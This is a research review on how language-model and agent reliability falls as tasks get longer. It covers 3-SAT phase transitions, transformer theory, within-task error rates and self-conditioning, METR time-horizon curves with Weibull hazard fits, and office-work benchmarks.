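Phase transitions in planning problems explain little about the best-known failures of language models. These transitions depend on the ratio of actions to facts, or of links to sites, rather than on plan length. The Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size, and the same method always finds it, so adding disks never brings the puzzle near a boundary between solvable and unsolvable. The same is true of Blocks World when any valid plan is accepted.

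River Crossing is a partial exception. It does have such a boundary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble at the largest solvable size for a three-person boat. But the boundary depends on the boat's capacity as well as the number of pairs.

The abrupt drop that Song and Cai found also comes from the agent rather than the puzzles, since GPT-4o-mini solved nearly half of the puzzles at a size where Claude Haiku 4.5 always failed.

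A better test would hold plan length constant and change the number of solutions. The navigation problems from NASA would suit it well, since every plan for 40 sites has 40 actions. Studies of language models on 3-SAT come close, because they can change the ratio of clauses to variables without changing the number of variables. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) also found the same kind of narrow transition in sets of ordinary sentences, where the model has to decide whether they can all be true together.

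### Language models on random 3-SAT

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence that models struggle near the transition, using about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables. In one version of the task, each clause became a person with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that gave everyone at least one thing they wanted. When asked to find a solution, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the transition, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it.

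The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate near the transition than the other models were on the easy formulas. The other models did better when a larger share of the possible assignments were solutions, which suggests that they relied partly on having many right answers available. R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. In its written reasoning, R1 tried a value, followed the consequences and went back when it reached a contradiction, while GPT-4o chose values one after another and never went back.

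R1's mistakes combined difficult search with the weaknesses described in earlier sections. It sometimes gave up before trying every branch. It also overlooked a clause in a list of 48 and, after backtracking, treated a variable it had just unset as still set. Harder problems give a model more opportunities to lose state in this way because the search has more branches.

With 10 variables there are only 1,024 assignments, few enough to check by hand. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. They did not find the same pattern. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so they scored close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where nearly every formula has a solution, and close to zero from 5.0 upward, where almost none does. If hardness near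 the transition were the main problem, accuracy should have dipped there and then recovered. GPT-5 and o1 did considerably better than the other models at the high ratios. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but the decline started at a higher ratio and was more gradual than the actual fall in the share of satisfiable formulas.

Differences in how the models guess may explain part of the disagreement. Hazra and colleagues suspect that their models guessed that no solution existed when the list of clauses was long. That guess is usually right above the transition, so it would produce the recovery they saw without any reasoning. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly guessed that a solution existed. Accuracy on random formulas is therefore hard to interpret when most formulas at a given ratio have the same answer.

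To rule out this kind of guessing, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical formulas. They started with a formula that had no solution and made it solvable with one small edit, such as reversing a value or deleting a clause. A model earned credit only if it classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answered "satisfiable" would be 50% accurate but earn no credit.

GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50. Most models without reasoning were below 20% at 25 variables. The models failed because the formulas got larger, not because they crossed the transition, since the ratio stayed between 3.5 and 4.0 at every size. The sizes are too far apart to show how abrupt the decline was.

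GPT-5's result does resemble that of a search program with a time limit. Only about 20% of its runs with 50 variables finished, and most of the others timed out. Performance could decline this way because the search takes longer than the time limit allows, even if the model makes no more errors per step than it does with fewer variables.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two variables and a simple method finds the answer in polynomial time. GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables, which is evidence that the difficulty of the search matters, not just the number of variables. But 2-SAT formulas become contradictory at about one clause per variable, so they can be much shorter, and this may explain part of the result. Both 3-SAT studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show where the best models of late 2026 would begin to fail.

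### What theorists have proved about transformers

Planning theory describes how hard a problem is for any method, while separate research examines what transformers in particular can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation without writing anything down. Written reasoning removes much of this limit. Hazra and colleagues explain that a transformer that writes a polynomial number of correct steps can in principle solve any problem that has a polynomial-time method. In theory, then, plans in an easy world such as Blocks World have no fixed maximum length, as long as the model writes enough steps and gets them right.

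A model that could represent the right method may still not learn it from training on short examples. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied whether a transformer that learns to check short plans can also check longer ones, and found that this depends on how actions change facts.

One example involves actions that add a colour to a bag or remove it. In the "well-formed" version, an action is legal only if it changes something, so a planner can't add red to a bag that already contains red. A transformer can then check for red by subtracting the number of removals from the number of additions and allowing for what was in the bag at the start. In the unrestricted version, adding red twice is legal, but the second addition has no effect. If a planner adds red twice to an empty bag and removes it once, the bag contains no red, but the count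 is still one. The transformer has to find the last action that added or removed red, which is much harder to learn in a way that works at any length.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they were trained on in every well-formed domain, and in domains where actions never make a fact false. They can't do this in some unrestricted STRIPS domains. In experiments that agreed with the theory, small models trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions remained accurate on well-formed plans of 101 to 200 actions, but their accuracy declined with length on the unrestricted version of the bag problem.

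The clearest contrast came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. When a single action covered every combination of lights, the model did no better than chance at checking longer plans. When each combination had its own action, which made the puzzle well-formed, it checked them perfectly. The puzzle was the same in both cases, so how a task is described can determine whether a model's ability extends to longer plans.

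These results concern models that judge a plan immediately, without writing out the state after each action. They don't apply directly to a reasoning model that keeps a written record of the state as it works. Checking a plan is also a different task from finding one.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the stronger claim that a transformer's design sets a depth beyond which its reasoning fails and training can't help. Guo estimates this depth at 19 to 31 steps for 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and argues that accuracy falls faster than exponentially beyond that depth. If correct, this would explain a sharp drop in accuracy without any change in the problems.

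The evidence is weaker than the claim. Guo tested addition with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 digits, so an estimate of 27 falls in the wide gap between 16 and 32. The proof also assumes that certain errors are roughly independent and grow at the same rate in each layer. The thesis defines depth as the number of written tokens multiplied by the number of layers. By that definition, a model with 32 layers passes a limit of 27 with its first token, so the measured limits must refer to something other than depth as defined.

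Guo also derives an upper bound on the length of plans. For a model with L layers and width d (the number of values it uses to represent each token), in a world with s states and a actions, the longest reliable plan grows no faster than

L² × log(d) / (log(s) + log(a)).

For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, Guo puts the limit at 89 steps in a Blocks World with four blocks, which has 73 states and 12 actions. The longest plans that models managed averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 steps, about 50 times shorter. Guo lists five possible reasons for the gap, including unfamiliar training data and attention spread over too much text, and estimates that they reduce the limit from 89 to about 31. That explains about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, rather than roughly half as Guo states, and leaves a factor of about 17 unexplained.

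The figure of 89 steps is uncertain because the formula gives only the rate of growth and omits a constant. With a constant of one, the same model could manage about 1,260 steps. Guo accepts that the bound is a guide to how planning ability scales, not a prediction of where a model will fail. But even the scaling is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan for the lift problem. If 89 steps is right for 32 layers, a model of the same width would need about 140 layers to produce a plan that long in the four-block world, and more in a world with more states.

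## Do individual steps become harder inside a longer task?

If errors simply compound, a step is as reliable in a long task as in a short one. The other explanations imply that steps become less reliable. Later steps might fail more often than earlier ones in the same task, or the same step might fail more often when the task is longer. Either change would make success fall faster than p^t, the success rate for t steps that each have accuracy p. Several researchers have tested for these changes by scoring each step of tasks so simple that the model never has to work out what to do next.

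### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total so far. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so only the execution can go wrong. "Turn accuracy" measures whether the model correctly updated its last stated total, even if that total was already wrong. "Task accuracy" measures whether every turn so far was right.

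The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Turn accuracy kept falling as the conversation went on. Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the task demands no extra knowledge.

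The near-perfect first turn makes the decline look larger than it is, because the total starts at zero and the first turn is only a lookup. Totals also tend to grow from two digits to three, which makes later additions a little harder. Models that did only lookups or only additions, with no total to maintain, stayed almost perfect over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when models received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

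### Errors that follow from earlier errors

The decline could come from the conversation getting longer or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is low even when every earlier answer is correct, past mistakes cannot be the reason. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes.

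Both effects appeared. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, while three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect in that condition. Planted errors made all of these models less accurate, regardless of size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of them. Difficult stretches of work could explain the clusters of errors that Rahman and colleagues had found in agents' runs, but not the drop in accuracy after an experimenter inserted errors.

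Planted errors may still do more harm than natural ones. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tests whether models repeat a move they have just seen fail. A word-for-word record of the failure made models more likely to repeat a move they would never have chosen themselves, but less likely to repeat their own typical mistakes, though they still repeated many of these.

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. Serval then raised one of the model's numbers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

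If a single error ruins a task, self-conditioning doesn't affect the success curve, because it begins only after the first error. It matters when an agent could still recover, since each mistake makes the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of it in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in online shopping and 20% on a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning. These are subjective judgements, and the notes leave out runs in which agents escaped the pattern.

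### Reasoning models and longer runs

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same however much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, these models had further training that rewarded correct results, which may weaken the habit of continuing a text in its existing style. Second, the conversation omits the model's thinking from earlier turns, so it handles each turn more independently.

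Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped some of them early on, but the checks filled the context window and introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task never depends on older ones.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six words. The results for reasoning models date from 2025. The last column shows the per-step accuracy each result would imply if errors occurred at a constant rate.

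| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Each model has only one measured length here, so we can't tell whether its errors occur at a constant rate. Adding a list of numbers also restricts the model less than following a plan does, because the model can add them in any order or in groups.

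### The same first steps in a short task and a long one

A more direct test compares the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four such experiments, partly because time-horizon data cannot settle the question. The task is a chain of small calculations,

x_k = a_k × x_{k−1} + b_k,

in which the model receives a starting number and two lists, one of a's and one of b's. From 2, for example, with a = 3 and b = 1, the next value is 7. All the values stay between 0 and 9, so the numbers never get bigger. The 48-step version of each problem begins with exactly the same 24 steps as the 24-step version.

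In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. It did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. If the error rate were constant, the two percentages should differ only by chance.

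Zhao fixed the design and main analysis before each experiment and used new problems each time, but did not file the plans with an outside registry. The loss appeared in all four experiments. The third column gives the task lengths, and the fourth gives how much less often the model got the shorter task's steps right when they were part of the longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Loss, in percentage points |
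|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needed longer tasks because it almost never made a mistake in the first 24 steps.

With the recommended settings, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loss came in steps 19 to 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in those six steps when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed when it continued for 24 more steps. The 1.8% figure rose to 5.4% in a later set of problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Step 24 uses the last entry in each list in the short task but a middle entry in the long one, and the last entry may be easier to find. The loss in gpt-oss-20b was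 less confined to the end. In steps 25 to 30, 7.2% of its runs failed in the longer task and 1.6% in the shorter one.

### What made the longer version harder

Doubling the task lengthens the lists in the prompt and also increases the number of steps the model must complete. Zhao separated these changes by giving the model lists of 48 entries but asking for only the first 24 values. That request needs an extra sentence, so Zhao also tested the shorter lists with the same sentence added. The differences between versions split the total loss in accuracy into three parts, shown in percentage points (rounding affects the last column). A negative number means that accuracy improved.

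| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for twice as many steps, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for essentially all of the loss, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. The model may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list. It also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, and the extra writing could have caused the errors. Most of its first errors in steps 19 to 24 could have come from reading a neighbouring entry, but with such small numbers many errors would fit that pattern by coincidence.

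In gpt-oss-20b, the lists account for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps accounts for about a third. Part of the loss comes from 69 of the model's 800 longest runs, which gave no readable answer and counted as failures. If all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points, but the part due to asking for more steps could be as small as 2.7 points.

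The later steps were no harder on their own. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, it failed between 1.4% and 4.6% of the time in each block of six steps, about as often as in any short task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* likewise found a stable error rate for separately sampled Tower of Hanoi moves.

Serval's ledger experiment also suggests that errors depend on what the model has to handle rather than how many steps it has taken. For each of 400 records, Qwen3-8B had to write the count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers, or flag the record if its code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for copying and adding stayed at 0.4% to 0.5%. But the error rate for flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second.

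The model did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. Many of the additional errors involved codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which can occur only late in the ledger. In others, the model mistook new codes for old ones. These mistakes rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740 as the number of old codes grew. Irrelevant text before each record harmed the count far more than the ledger's length did. It made the count go wrong in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on copying and adding.

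In practice, a longer task usually involves more steps and more material, such as a larger codebase. On this evidence, an agent may start to fail because of the extra material even if it could carry out the extra steps.

### Unrelated tasks in one prompt

Steps can also become less reliable when they are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several of them in one prompt. They used separate runs to measure the model's accuracy on the same questions asked alone. With ten difficult science questions in the prompt, the per-question accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. If a job needed all ten answers and each had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, it would succeed 48% of the time.

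The loss was smaller when the test used the full set of science questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% when it answered them one at a time and 88.7% when it answered six at a time. Some smaller models lost much more accuracy, including one with seven billion parameters that fell from 49.1% to 23.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. In the open models, reasoning per question shrank roughly as k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions, so with ten questions each received about 29% of its usual amount. The models shortened their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question, and they failed most often on the questions that needed the most reasoning. The prompts were far below the models' length limits. Imposing a cutoff on the reasoning also hurt accuracy most on the questions that needed the most reasoning, which supports this explanation.

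But shorter reasoning does not seem to explain Zhao's main result. On the chain of calculations, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the task doubled in length, 195 tokens instead of 144. When Zhao wrote out each calculation separately, so that no step depended on the one before, the model wrote slightly less per step in the longer version, as Li and colleagues would predict, and its accuracy on the first 24 calculations was 3.6 points lower than in the shorter version. Accuracy on individual steps can therefore fall in a longer task even when the steps don't depend on each other.

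*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on up to 2,000 simple items in one prompt. One task was to count the positive film reviews. Success rates declined slightly between about 20 and 100 items, then collapsed, and at 2,000 items every model succeeded less than 20% of the time. The number of items affected success more than the length of the text did.

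A constant accuracy of 99.9% per item would produce much the same curve, as in the earlier Tower of Hanoi example, so this pattern does not show that individual items became harder. Chen and colleagues also limited answers to 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item at the largest size.

### How much steeper than p^t?

Success in Zhao's pilot fell much more steeply than a constant error rate per step would predict. Zhao compared success on all 48 steps with the square of each problem's success rate at the halfway point, which is what a constant error rate would produce. Actual success was 49.5 percentage points lower on average, so at most 22% of the runs can have got all 48 steps right. Since 87% of the runs on the 24-step version succeeded, a constant error rate would have given at least 76%. Doubling the task lowered success by at least 65 points, whereas a constant error rate can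 never lower it by more than 25. For gpt-oss-20b, success on all 96 steps was only 13.2 points below the squared halfway rate.

Larger models show a similar pattern on other mechanical tasks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools. The tasks included adding long numbers and replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success on N steps roughly followed

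exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the initial error rate and α measures how fast the rate grows with the length of the task. If α is 1, the formula reduces to steady compounding. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value close to 1 has a large effect over many steps, since 1.03^99 is about 19.

Other curves with a plateau and a steep fall fitted these results about as well, so the formula does not identify the cause. The models also answered ten problems in each prompt, and all ten got longer together, so the effect that Li and colleagues describe may have contributed to the fall.

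Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a cause. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of the preceding text. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text, and that the model makes a mistake when their sum crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length c is

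1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where r measures the noise. Success stays near 100% while the accumulated inaccuracy is well below the threshold, then falls quickly.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One was the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, in which the prompt supplied the procedure and asked for only the first c moves. The formula fitted well except when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, where the model may have switched between methods. A good fit does not prove that attention is the cause.

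The table compares the three curves for imaginary planners that all succeed half the time at 100 steps. The third column uses α = 1.03.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Hou, Zhou and colleagues | Raju and Netrapalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 35% | 1% | 27% |
| 200 | 25% | under 0.1% | 16% |

When a task grows from 50 steps to 100, success falls by 21 points if the error rate is constant and by more than 40 under either of the other two curves. Those two curves are almost identical up to 100 steps and then diverge, so we cannot tell from shorter tasks how low success will be on longer ones.

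There is strong evidence against a constant error rate for reasoning models from 2025 working without tools on repetitive tasks. How much faster success falls than p^t predicts varies widely between models and tasks, and no single correction covers them all. No experiment of this kind has measured the effect in the best models of late 2026 or in agents doing varied work with tools. Claude Opus 5, a recent model, did lose accuracy when tasks shared a prompt, but those tasks were independent questions, not steps in a plan.

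### A test for frontier agents

Zhao recommends that benchmark designers create tasks that begin the same way but differ in length, and record whether the work is correct at a fixed checkpoint. A software job in two stages, each with its own automatic tests, would suit a frontier agent. In some runs the agent would receive only the first stage and its files, and in others the whole job. In a third group of runs it would receive all the files but have to complete only the first stage, and in a fourth it would start the second stage from a correct version of the first.

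If errors compound steadily, the first stage should pass equally often in the first three groups. A lower pass rate in the third group than in the first would suggest that the extra material makes the stage harder. A lower rate in the second group than in the third would suggest that the longer assignment does. The fourth group would show whether the second stage is harder after the agent has done the first. This comparison has to be made within each job, because runs that pass the first stage come disproportionately from easier jobs.

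The first stage must be hard enough for the agent to fail sometimes, or there will be nothing to compare. About 200 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs should be spread over many different jobs.

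## Is the drop sharp in realistic work?

The steepest declines in the earlier sections come from puzzles and repetitive exercises, most of them done without tools. Agents that write software or do office work fail more gradually as tasks get longer. On average, their success rate falls more slowly than it would if errors compounded at a constant rate. But an average across many kinds of task can fall gradually even if success on each kind drops abruptly, and the data only partly settle whether it does.

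### How METR draws its success curve

METR's time-horizon data are the main evidence on software work. Drew Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR collects them. The 2026 version has 228 tasks in 79 families, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. Each task typically gets about four timed attempts by software engineers. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

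METR then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets the slope. If b is 1, an agent succeeds 91% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 9% of the time on tasks ten times as long.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But a 50% horizon alone does not show how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. That depends on the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and estimates of both exist for several earlier models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*,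 quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. The last column shows the 80% horizon that a constant hazard would predict.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 estimate | 55 min | 20 min | 18 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

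Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is close to what a constant hazard would predict, while those of the two newer models are much shorter, so their success declines over a wider range of task lengths. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same ratio as Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about two hours.

The estimates for the newest models are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and that the model was close to solving the whole set.

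### A hazard that seems to fall

Ord's half-life model assumed a constant hazard. In early 2026, Gus Hamilton tested this assumption by fitting the Weibull distribution, a standard curve from survival analysis that allows the hazard to change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon h, the chance of success is

0.5^((t/h)^k).

If the shape k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches the half-life model. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles.

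Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and the difference was statistically significant. Ord reports that the values for agents cluster around 0.6, while the value for people is about 0.37. Zhao describes Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. k changed little as models improved over the years, and nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard at every stage of a task. The result convinced Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard, mainly because k was below 1 for every model.

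For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Suppose a constant-hazard agent, a typical agent and a person all have the same 50% horizon. On tasks twice that long, the constant-hazard agent would succeed 25% of the time, the typical agent 35% and the person 41%. On tasks a tenth that long, the rates would be 93%, 84% and 74%.

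For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the choice of curve matters most at high success rates.

| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours |

The success rate falls from 90% to 10% over a 22-fold increase in task length if the hazard is constant, and over about a 170-fold increase if k is 0.6. Neither drop is sharp. In Song and Cai's puzzles, by contrast, an agent went from certain success to almost certain failure when three facts were added.

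The top row is much less certain than the others. A shape of 0.9, the upper end of the range for the best models, would raise the 99% horizon from 84 seconds to about 15 minutes. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The two curves nearly match where there is plenty of data but diverge where there is little, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

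The fits for single models are noisy too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a lower k, closer to the human value. But its estimated k was about the same as other agents', and Ord could not explain why.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling hazard on METR's curve does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Each task in the data has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks, which vary in difficulty as well as length. Combining easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall, as in the earlier example of an agent with two half-lives. Zhao has worked out how large this effect is.

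If the logistic curve's b is 1 or less, tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, provided the hazard varies between tasks in the right way. Tasks with rising hazards can also reproduce it. In general, the curve is compatible with any within-task shape k equal to b or higher, so it sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. METR therefore could not rule out a hazard that rises within every task by measuring the curve, however precisely.

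The slope b is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the table of horizons above, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 meet this condition. But Zhao's own fit to one release of METR's data gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11, so the result for a single model depends on the details of the fit.

In the extreme case, an agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Such an agent might complete 90% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the 27-hour tasks. Its average success rate would fall gradually between those lengths, but running it again on any task would give the same result. Its "hazard" would therefore describe the collection of tasks rather than any risk during a run.

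Real agents come closer to this extreme than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's sets of repeated runs, in which one agent attempts one task several times. If success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets should have had every run succeed or every run fail. The actual figure was 83%. *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, shows the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and in all of eight attempts 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only 2% of the time.

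The agreement weakens near the limit of an agent's ability. METR's set has 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, so its results were mixed on ten, or about half.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can provide more information about k than the curve can. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If it succeeds on both shorter runs more often than on the single longer one, the risk must more than double when the length doubles, so k is above 1.

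Zhao gives an example in which b is 0.8 and several kinds of task produce the same curve. At the 50% horizon, a single run succeeds half the time whatever the value of k, but the chance that two runs both succeed depends on k.

| Within each task | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|
| Falling hazard (k = 0.8) | 33% |
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 36% |
| Rising hazard (k = 2) | 43% |
| Always or never solved | 50% |

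Zhao then applied this method to METR's public data, focusing on models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The median estimate of k for these models was about 1.9 in the newer release and 2.6 in the older one. In the main analysis of the newer release, k was significantly above 1 for nine of the ten models. No analysis that counted as formal evidence found k significantly below 1 for any model. An anonymous submission under review independently reached a similar conclusion.

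If k were 2, the success rate on tasks of a given difficulty would fall much more steeply than the average curve. Doubling the length would multiply the accumulated risk by four, so a 90% success rate would fall to 66% and a 50% rate to 6%. With a constant hazard, they would fall to 81% and 25%.

The result has two weaknesses. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, k was not significantly above 1 for any of the ten models in the newer data. The method also assumes that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao found in experiments with chains of calculations that this can be false. Longer tasks may be harder from the start, perhaps because they come with more files or instructions, and this would raise the estimate of k even if the hazard never rose during a run. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, so they can't show whether the hazard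 rose during runs or longer tasks were harder from the start.

Another analysis that Zhao cites measured consistency across four runs. The task length at which all four succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant within each task, that length would be four times shorter. At the measured ratio, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs on tasks of around 11 or 12 hours.

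### Office work and research

Task length often has less effect on success outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge how well models did text-based tasks from many occupations. For tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, models produced work of at least minimally sufficient quality roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

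The task length at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's horizons. At that pace, it would have grown nearly 50-fold over those 15 months, while success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only about 10 points. The curve of success against task length is so flat that a small improvement in success moves the horizon a long way. The title of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* refers to the difference between steep and flat curves. If success fell steeply with task length, automation would reach tasks of each length suddenly, like a wave, whereas a flat curve means that performance rises on short and long tasks together, like a tide.

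The effect of length also varies between kinds of work within one benchmark. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and tested ten open models over 23,392 runs. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Merging several spreadsheets may take a person hours but an agent only a few commands, so the benchmark also records how many actions each task should need.

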